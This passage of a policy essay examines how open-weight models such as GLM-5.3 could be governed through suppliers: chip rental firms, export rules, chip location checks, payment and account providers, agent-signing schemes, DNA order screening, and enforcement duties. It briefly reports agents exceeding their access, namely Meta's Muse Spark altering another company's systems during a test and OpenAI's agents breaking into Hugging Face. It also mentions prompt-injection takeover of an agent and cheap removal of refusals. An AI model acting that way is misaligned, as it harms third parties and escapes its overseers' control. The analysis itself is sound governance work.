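Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 still depends on suppliers for things a download can't provide, such as the chips to run the model, a bank account, a company's customer records or a strand of DNA. Any of these suppliers could refuse to provide them.

### What a chip rental company can see

A host runs the model and reads the requests, while a company that only rents out chips lets customers install whatever they like on its machines.

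*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) assesses what suppliers of computing power can do with their existing systems. They can keep records, check identities and close accounts, and they can probably tell a big training run from large-scale inference. But they can't verify the details of a customer's work, or block a particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Suppliers' records are still quite detailed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips are connected, and the power and network capacity they use. Software using signals like these has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work.

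Even perfect monitoring of computing use would do little to distinguish misuse of open models from legitimate use, because most of the misuse is inference, and running GLM-5.3 to fix flaws takes about as much computing power as running it to exploit them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats recognising malicious cyber activity from data on computing use as an unsolved problem.

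A company that rents out computers may notice when one of them attempts to log in to thousands of strangers' servers. But a customer can write an exploit against their own copy of a browser without contacting a victim.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend this duty to suppliers of computing power. A 2023 US executive order called for cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training large models. The Commerce Department was still working on the detailed rule in 2024, and the order had been revoked by the end of January 2025.

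Ansari also describes a proposal for companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, which wouldn't require reading anyone's data. This could work for training, but misuse of a finished model takes far less computing. If Anthropic's day-long browser test ran on eight H200 chips, it used 192 chip-hours. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, would take about seven million chip-hours on the same type of chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed. A threshold low enough to catch the browser test would also cover nearly everyone who rents a large machine for a day.

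One rule on checking customers' identities is already in force, but it covers only some chip exports. In January 2026, the US began considering sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters must describe how the buyer will check its customers so that military and weapons users can't get remote access, and must list the intended remote customers in certain countries (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

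Identity checks would deter some criminals and give investigators a name to start from. They would be less effective against a group that can rent through a respectable-looking company, or from a supplier in a country that doesn't require them.

### The US rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had treated cloud computing capacity as outside those controls since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. BIS (2026) presents its new rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to close this gap.

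Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule under which suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres. It covers any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

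"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that work as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, far more than the eight that GLM-5.3 runs on.

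The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt too.

Apart from an exemption for recommendation systems, the rule applies regardless of what the customer does with the chips. It covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 of them to sort parcels, but not a criminal group in Europe that rents eight to write exploits. The rule is meant to stop rival countries' companies from training advanced models, so it would be unfair to judge it as a control on misuse.

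The export rule may still help with misuse indirectly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres now have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A company that has built a system for these checks can use it for other purposes. *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one rental company that blocked internet addresses in the listed countries and tightened identity checks for all its customers. The address block is the weaker measure because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, which an internet address doesn't reveal.

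### Moving the controls into the chip

A rule about customers fails when a chip reaches someone the seller never dealt with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Some researchers would therefore build the controls into the hardware.

The simplest version checks where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

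More ambitious designs would limit what the chip can do. In one, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each hold a usage allowance, and the chip stops working when the allowances run out unless an authority renews them. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would need 400 million transistors, equal to only half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published figures on how much this would reduce speed.

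The time needed is a bigger problem than the space. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the controls would start to matter between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Chips already sold would keep working without the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which favours hardware controls, accepts this and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which also took years and was still worth doing. The comparison works for the total amount of computing power not covered by the controls. But while each old car taken off the road reduces pollution, removing most old chips would not stop a criminal group that needs only eight, and it will be able to find that many for many years.

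Nvidia objects on security grounds. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", pointing out that they also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, it called such features a gift to hackers. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, replies that these could neither switch a chip off nor reveal what it was computing. I think that is a good defence of location checks, but not of the allowance design, which is a kill switch. Ansari thinks many governments would never accept a kill switch that another country controlled.

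The civil-liberties problem gets worse as the controls become more useful. A location check reveals little about a chip's owner, but it does nothing about misuse inside a permitted country. A chip that could detect an exploit in progress would have to inspect its owner's work, even if the owner were a journalist, doctor or lawyer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* avoids this by starting with modest rules that would require chips to log large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and check in with an authority periodically. These rules wouldn't restrict how anyone uses a model, so they wouldn't stop an exploit.

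These controls don't apply to small models that people can run on their own computers. At about five bits per weight, the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.8 takes up around 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. To restrict its use, a government would have to put controls in ordinary computers.

Location checks are the only part of this agenda close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way of showing that nobody has diverted them. The chip industry's association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it (both reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). The text that a House committee passed in March also accepts periodic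 inspections instead of tracking. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections need to be unannounced, or the owner can move the chips first. Nvidia has meanwhile decided to make certain overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

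### Accounts, payments and connectors

An agent that does anything beyond its own machine needs someone else's service. The shop's agent might use the shop's email, cloud storage and accounting software, and might make payments.

The agent could reach the accounting software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting applications to tools and data sources. The programmer logs in and approves the connection, and the accounting company issues a digital pass that allows the agent to read invoices but not issue refunds. The agent presents the pass with every request. If it tries to refund every customer, the accounting company's server rejects the requests, whether the underlying model is GLM-5.3 or Claude. The company can also cancel the pass at any time.

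The protocol is a poor place for a control because it makes components easy to swap, a feature praised in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. A programmer can replace one connector with another in an afternoon. The accounting company is a better place for a control because it holds the invoices.

Payments work similarly. If the shop gives its agent a card with a $200 limit, the bank enforces the limit even if a hidden instruction has taken over the agent. Payment companies can also pressure businesses, as they did with Civitai, but only those that need to take money from the public. Someone who runs a model at home and sells nothing has no payment account to lose, and a thief may prefer stolen cards or cryptocurrency.

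Email and cloud companies can close accounts that send fraudulent messages or store stolen files. The user can open another account elsewhere, so closures mostly add delay and expense. They are still useful against fraud that depends on sending millions of messages cheaply.

### How a website can tell who runs an agent

Websites have long tried to distinguish people from programs. Now that many people send agents to shop or book for them, a website may also want to know whose agent is visiting. One method, called Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures:

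1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and expires after a short time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or for long.
3. The request also states where to find the public key. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the key and checks the signature.
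4. The website then decides whether to let the agent in, limit what it can do or refuse it.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests this way, the internet company Cloudflare was checking signatures for the websites it protects, and Visa had used the same method in a scheme for shopping agents. These large companies have reputations to protect, and they benefit from proving who they are.

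A valid signature shows which website published the key, but not which model is running or whether the operator is honest. A criminal can register a website too, or leave an agent's requests unsigned and hope it passes for a person. The scheme restrains bad operators only on websites that turn away unsigned agents and are good at spotting them. It is more useful for assigning blame. If a signed agent misbehaves, the website it visited knows whom to complain to and can block every other agent with the same key.

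### Screening DNA orders

People who fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon often point to companies that make DNA to order as a place for safety controls. A model can suggest a DNA sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from these companies.

A customer orders DNA by submitting its sequence through the company's website. A careful company checks who the customer is and whether they work somewhere with a reason to buy DNA. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a biologist looks at the order and may ask what it is for. The company then makes the DNA, refuses, or reports the customer to the authorities. These checks are the same whichever AI model, if any, helped with the design.

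Much of this screening has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen orders, and the group estimates that they have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which left out privately funded buyers. It planned to reduce the shortest stretch of DNA that companies must check from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a binding duty to screen in December 2025.

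Tests of screening have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including members of the consortium, and that 36 had sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that they had used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different, and that screening software missed many of the results. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so we don't know how many would have been dangerous.

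The second result is encouraging because the companies could fix the fault centrally. A customer can't download an old copy of the supplier.

The fifth of the market that doesn't screen orders matters more than its size suggests, because a refused customer needs to find only one such company. As an invented example, suppose 80 per cent of harmful orders go to companies that screen, those companies catch 90 per cent of them, and half of the refused customers find another source. By the formula used earlier for hosts, screening then prevents 36 per cent of harmful orders (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50). If a law shut out suppliers that don't screen, so that every order was screened, and only a tenth of refused customers found another source, the figure would be 81 per cent. Small machines that make DNA in the laboratory could undo much of this gain unless their makers build in screening too.

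### Which suppliers are hardest to replace?

As with hosts, a supplier's power over its users depends on how much it costs them to leave, and that varies enormously.

| What the user needs | What they could use instead | Who would struggle to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A connector | Another connector, or one they write themselves | Hardly anyone |
| An email or cloud account | Another provider | People who need a long-established account |
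| Rented chips | Another rental company, their own chips or a smaller model | Small groups that need the largest models |
| A way to take payments | Cryptocurrency or another payment company | Businesses that sell to the public |
| Made-to-order DNA | A supplier that doesn't screen, or their own machine | Most people without laboratory training |
| A particular victim's money or data | Nothing | Everyone |

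The last row is different because the user isn't choosing a supplier. A thief who wants the online shop's customer list has to get it from wherever the shop keeps it. Even if the thief changes the model, the harness and the chips, the company that stores the list can still demand a second proof of identity or notice someone copying 48,000 records at three in the morning. These checks protect only what that company holds, and the company has to be ready for every attacker. But they don't need cooperation from anyone who hosts or distributes the model or sells chips to run it.

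### Harms that need no outside supplier

Some harmful uses of AI models don't involve a supplier of computing power or outside services. A person can run a small model on a laptop and ask it for advice on stalking a former partner, or use it to write a threatening letter or make a sexual image of a classmate, and nobody else has to process the request. A model running on someone's own computer can also encourage them to hurt themselves.

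People often need a service to spread the results. A social network can remove the image, and an email company can block a letter sent to thousands of people. But the stalker doesn't need to publish the advice, and making the image wrongs the classmate even if it stays on one person's computer. For these harms, the only technical safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model and any filter the user chooses to keep.

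## Who should be required to enforce, and what would that do to competition?

Z.ai chose to train refusals into GLM-5.3, and most hosts, repositories and harness makers also decide for themselves how much to check. In July 2026 American technology companies began arguing publicly about whether governments should leave these choices voluntary. Kimi K3 had just come out, and officials in Washington were reportedly considering whether to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models.

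### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, warned the government against "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including nearly every kind of company that could enforce a safety rule: chip makers (Nvidia and AMD), hosts (Together AI and Fireworks AI), a repository (Hugging Face) and harness makers (OpenCode and OpenClaw).

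The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They don't propose requiring any signatory to enforce anything.

They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. Users of an open-source program want security holes fixed because the holes put them at risk, but a criminal has no reason to install a version of GLM-5.3 that refuses more requests.

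Google and OpenAI signed, though both sell closed models. Anthropic was the only leading American lab that didn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using open models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

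Amodei would instead require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the test. The question became urgent within a month, when GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back. Holding both models to the same standard would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Amodei can therefore oppose a blanket ban on open models and still support a rule that would keep the most capable ones off the market, which would help Anthropic commercially. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the rule wrong, but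 it is a good reason for someone else to write the test.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, who created the free website software Drupal, supports open weights and also wants regulation. In his essay *Responsibility follows control*, he argues that each actor should answer for the decisions it controls. He compares this with drink-driving laws. States license drivers and set alcohol limits. They also license bars, and in many states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the harm that follows.

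Under Buytaert's scheme, developers would be responsible for testing and release, repositories for showing where a model came from and checking its files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He doesn't mention hosts. By his rule, they should have a large share of the responsibility, because a host can read every request and refuse any of them.

The rule works well for accidents. If the online shop's agent deletes the order table, whoever set its permissions could have prevented it. But a criminal group that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines controls the whole system, and the law already forbids what it is doing. The developer was the last outsider who could have stopped the group from getting the model, just before publishing it.

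Buytaert would let a government block a model's publication only if the model made mass-casualty or similarly widespread harm much easier, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger without just moving access to another country or website. If 60 per cent of the blocked use would continue with another model, blocking would still prevent the other 40 per cent. Buytaert doesn't say whether that would be enough to meet the second condition.

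### Should governments wait for the first disaster?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks open weights probably won't last but wouldn't campaign against them now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he argues that people would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so advocates should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions, but not of criminals with open models. In the criminals' case, he expects hacking to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to act long before the internet collapses.

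He makes a similar argument about biological weapons. AI will make an attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective, and he argues that an anthrax letter that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two points.

As a rough calculation, suppose people attempt AI-assisted attacks at random, once every two years on average, and open models take six months to go from the doubling to the thousandfold increase. The chance of at least one attempt during those six months is 22 per cent, or 63 per cent if AI also made attempts four times as common. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent, but the warning he would be relying on could easily not come.

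A ban on open weights after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every published copy in use. So waiting makes sense only if the warning comes while the best open models are still too weak to cause the disaster. I find Alexander persuasive on hacking, where damage builds up gradually and software makers can fix flaws in the meantime, but much less so on biology.

### Could developers release models in stages?

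Some researchers want several levels of access to model weights, rather than a choice between publishing them and keeping them secret. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes leaving most models open but letting only verified researchers download those that cross a danger threshold. The idea comes from medical databases such as UK Biobank, whose operators check who is asking before they share sensitive data.

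Model leaks are harder to contain than most leaks because one copy can supply everybody. If 300 researchers had the weights and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 78 per cent. Özcan and colleagues also suggest letting researchers use a model in a closed environment without giving them the weights, which avoids this problem.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could download models in the learning tier. The exploration tier would require more registration and monitoring as capability rises. Nobody could download frontier models, but vetted organisations could use them through a host. An independent body would assign each model to the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety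 record.

Autonomy is an awkward measure for open weights because it depends heavily on the harness. GLM-5.3 answers one question at a time in a chat window but works alone for hours in OpenCode, and the user chooses the harness after downloading the model. A regulator would have to assume the most autonomous use, which would put many ordinary coding models in the top tier.

### What the law requires now

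| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documentation duties, lighter for open-source models; safety duties for the largest models | No mandatory federal tests; California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans |
| Someone who modifies a model | A developer's duties, but only after a very large modification | Few specific duties |
| Host | No general duty to screen requests | No general duty to screen requests, but sanctions can limit whom it deals with |
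| Repository | Must let people report illegal content, and respond | No general duty to test models |
| Product builder | Depends on what the product is for | Mostly ordinary consumer and liability law |
| User | Criminal law | Criminal law |

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence requires a separate deal for some commercial uses. Moonshot therefore probably lost the exemption when it began charging hosts for Kimi K3.

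The Act requires a developer to test a model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act's systemic-risk threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. A model could be this good at hacking and still fall below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

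California's threshold is ten times higher, and its most extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Moonshot's annualized sales were about a fifth of that in March 2026.

The EU's rule for modifiers misses the change that matters most for misuse, which is reducing a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model right at the 10²⁵ threshold, that much computing would cost about $10 million at the rental price given earlier. The House report discussed below puts the cost at $4,400 for reducing GLM-5.3's refusals from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

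The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for new models apparently excludes those with open weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that this exclusion makes no sense for a company like Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, which would exempt it from the review even though it might have the same fault.

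### Why acceptable-use policies are hard to enforce

Some developers attach a list of forbidden uses to their weights, as Meta did when it banned military use of its Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it couldn't withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues take the case as evidence that licence terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

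Such a policy can fail because anyone who gets a copy from a friend or another website may never have agreed to it. It may also contradict the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* gives the example of Alibaba, which has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most of the models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The standard definition of open source also bars licences from excluding any field of work.

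Even a well-drafted licence may lack a legal basis. Open-source licences rely mainly on copyright, which protects human authorship, but a training run produces weights automatically. No court has settled whether copyright covers weights. A developer would also have to discover a breach before enforcing the licence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese military project to run models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet, where no developer could see how they were used.

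These policies influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect. A large host might refuse to serve a customer who breaks one, and a shop might avoid a model whose terms it can't meet. But the policies add very little deterrence for someone already willing to break the criminal law.

### What Washington has done about Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China published a report on how American companies use Chinese open models. They fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it.

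Their investigation shows why such use is hard to track. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told investigators that replacing one of them could take six months but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately. This suggests that switching is often quite easy for a legitimate company.

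The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and support for American open models. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These measures address dependence on China but would do little about misuse, because federal contract rules wouldn't affect criminals, and an American model with its safeguards removed would be just as useful to them.

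The executive branch has also avoided a general ban. In June it held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved adding them (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*). Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, but the list restricts what companies can sell to Z.ai, so it didn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

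### Does charging money make a model easier to regulate?

A company can download a model under the MIT licence without paying anyone or signing a contract. Airbnb and DoorDash both told House investigators that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had never paid one. A government that wanted to restrict their use of the models could not do so by banning transactions with the developer, because there would be none to ban.

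Kimi K3 is different because large hosts have to sign a contract with Moonshot, which sanctions could forbid. As Interconnected puts it, "With revenue comes regulability". The Commerce Department could also block these contracts under a little-used rule that covers technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries.

The government could also use these powers to let American hosts deal with Moonshot only if they identify their customers and screen requests for attacks. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run it themselves, so conditions on hosts could affect a large share of its American use.

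But Moonshot could stop requiring a contract. Suppose American hosts sell $200 million of K3 a year and pay Moonshot 30 per cent, or $60 million. If the government forbids the contracts, Moonshot loses that $60 million. It could then let American hosts use K3 for free at no further loss, leaving the government to restrict the download itself, which courts might not allow. A condition mild enough to keep the contracts worth having would therefore give the government more lasting influence than a ban.

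American hosts could also switch to a model with a permissive licence, such as GLM-5.3-Flash. American customers could buy K3 from a foreign host, in which case the host has the contract with Moonshot and the customer deals only with the host.

Congress could avoid the licence problem by regulating hosts directly. A law requiring every American host of a capable model to screen requests would apply to Flash as well as K3. Moonshot's contracts matter mainly because officials could act on them with powers they already have.

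### What enforcement duties would do to competition

Any such law would cost small hosts more relative to their size. Suppose each host has to spend $500,000 a year on specialist staff and audits, plus 2 per cent of its revenue on running filters. If a public body supplied a standard filter, test and audit procedure, the fixed cost might fall to $50,000. The table uses these invented figures.

| Host's annual revenue | Cost if it builds its own system | Cost with shared tools |
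|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 12% of revenue | 3% of revenue |
| $50 million | 3% | 2.1% |
| $5 billion | 2% | 2% |

Hosts of the same model compete largely on price, so a host that has to spend 12 per cent of its revenue on enforcement would struggle against one that spends 2 per cent. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

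The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began in 2018. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, so a new duty may not favour large companies permanently.

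If lawmakers exempted small hosts, criminals would look for an exempt one. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on the model, so that any host of a model above a tested danger threshold would have to screen requests, whatever the host's revenue. Hosts of weaker models would be exempt. Amodei's testing proposal uses a similar threshold. Small hosts would still need the shared tools, and free filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard could provide some of them.

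Companies can also use safety as an excuse for tying, which means making customers buy a second product in order to get the first. IBM once leased its calculating machines on condition that customers used only IBM's punch cards, and argued that poor cards would damage the machines. In 1936 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument, because IBM could have required cards that met a specification and let anyone make them. The European Commission used similar reasoning about Google's ban on Android forks. If Z.ai required people to run GLM-5.3 in its own harness, ZCode, for safety, a regulator could ask whether Z.ai would accept OpenCode with equivalent permission checks. A refusal would suggest that Z.ai was mainly trying to sell ZCode.

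A company that reviews its rivals has the same temptation. Under its GLM-5.3 licence, Z.ai could approve competing hosts slowly, ask them for commercial secrets, or find faults it would overlook in itself. It could address this concern by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and letting an independent tester decide. Toh and Jain would give an independent body a similar role in assigning models to tiers. Such a body would need funding, which shouldn't come only from the companies it approves.

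### Which duties would survive users moving abroad?

A user who dislikes an American host's rules can switch to a host in another country within minutes. But contracts or privacy rules often limit where ordinary businesses can send their data, so a screening duty on American hosts would bind these businesses much more firmly than it would bind criminals.

MacCarthy regards offshore hosts as the main enforcement problem, but thinks a ban on dangerous models would still help because American law covers Hugging Face and the big American cloud providers. Other sources would be harder to find and less trustworthy. This argument is plausible for Kimi K3, whose weights take up more than 1.5 terabytes and need a large cluster. It is much less plausible for a model that fits on a laptop, because people could easily share copies with each other.

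He would also make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. This could influence Alibaba or Moonshot, which want American customers, but a lab that gave its weights away and earned nothing in America would have little to lose by ignoring the rule. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that China would have to cooperate, and think it might do so on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, which threaten China too.

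Duties on product builders are harder to escape. If a company sells a coding agent to American businesses, a court can act against its American sales wherever its engineers and servers are, even if it can't always reach its staff. The same applies to a company that delivers DNA to American laboratories. These duties don't cover a harness that someone downloads for free or a machine that makes DNA at home.

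A duty on the organisation that holds the money or data applies wherever the attacker is. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese attack tool running on a DeepSeek model. Wherever that model was running, the banks were in South Korea and had to follow South Korean security rules.
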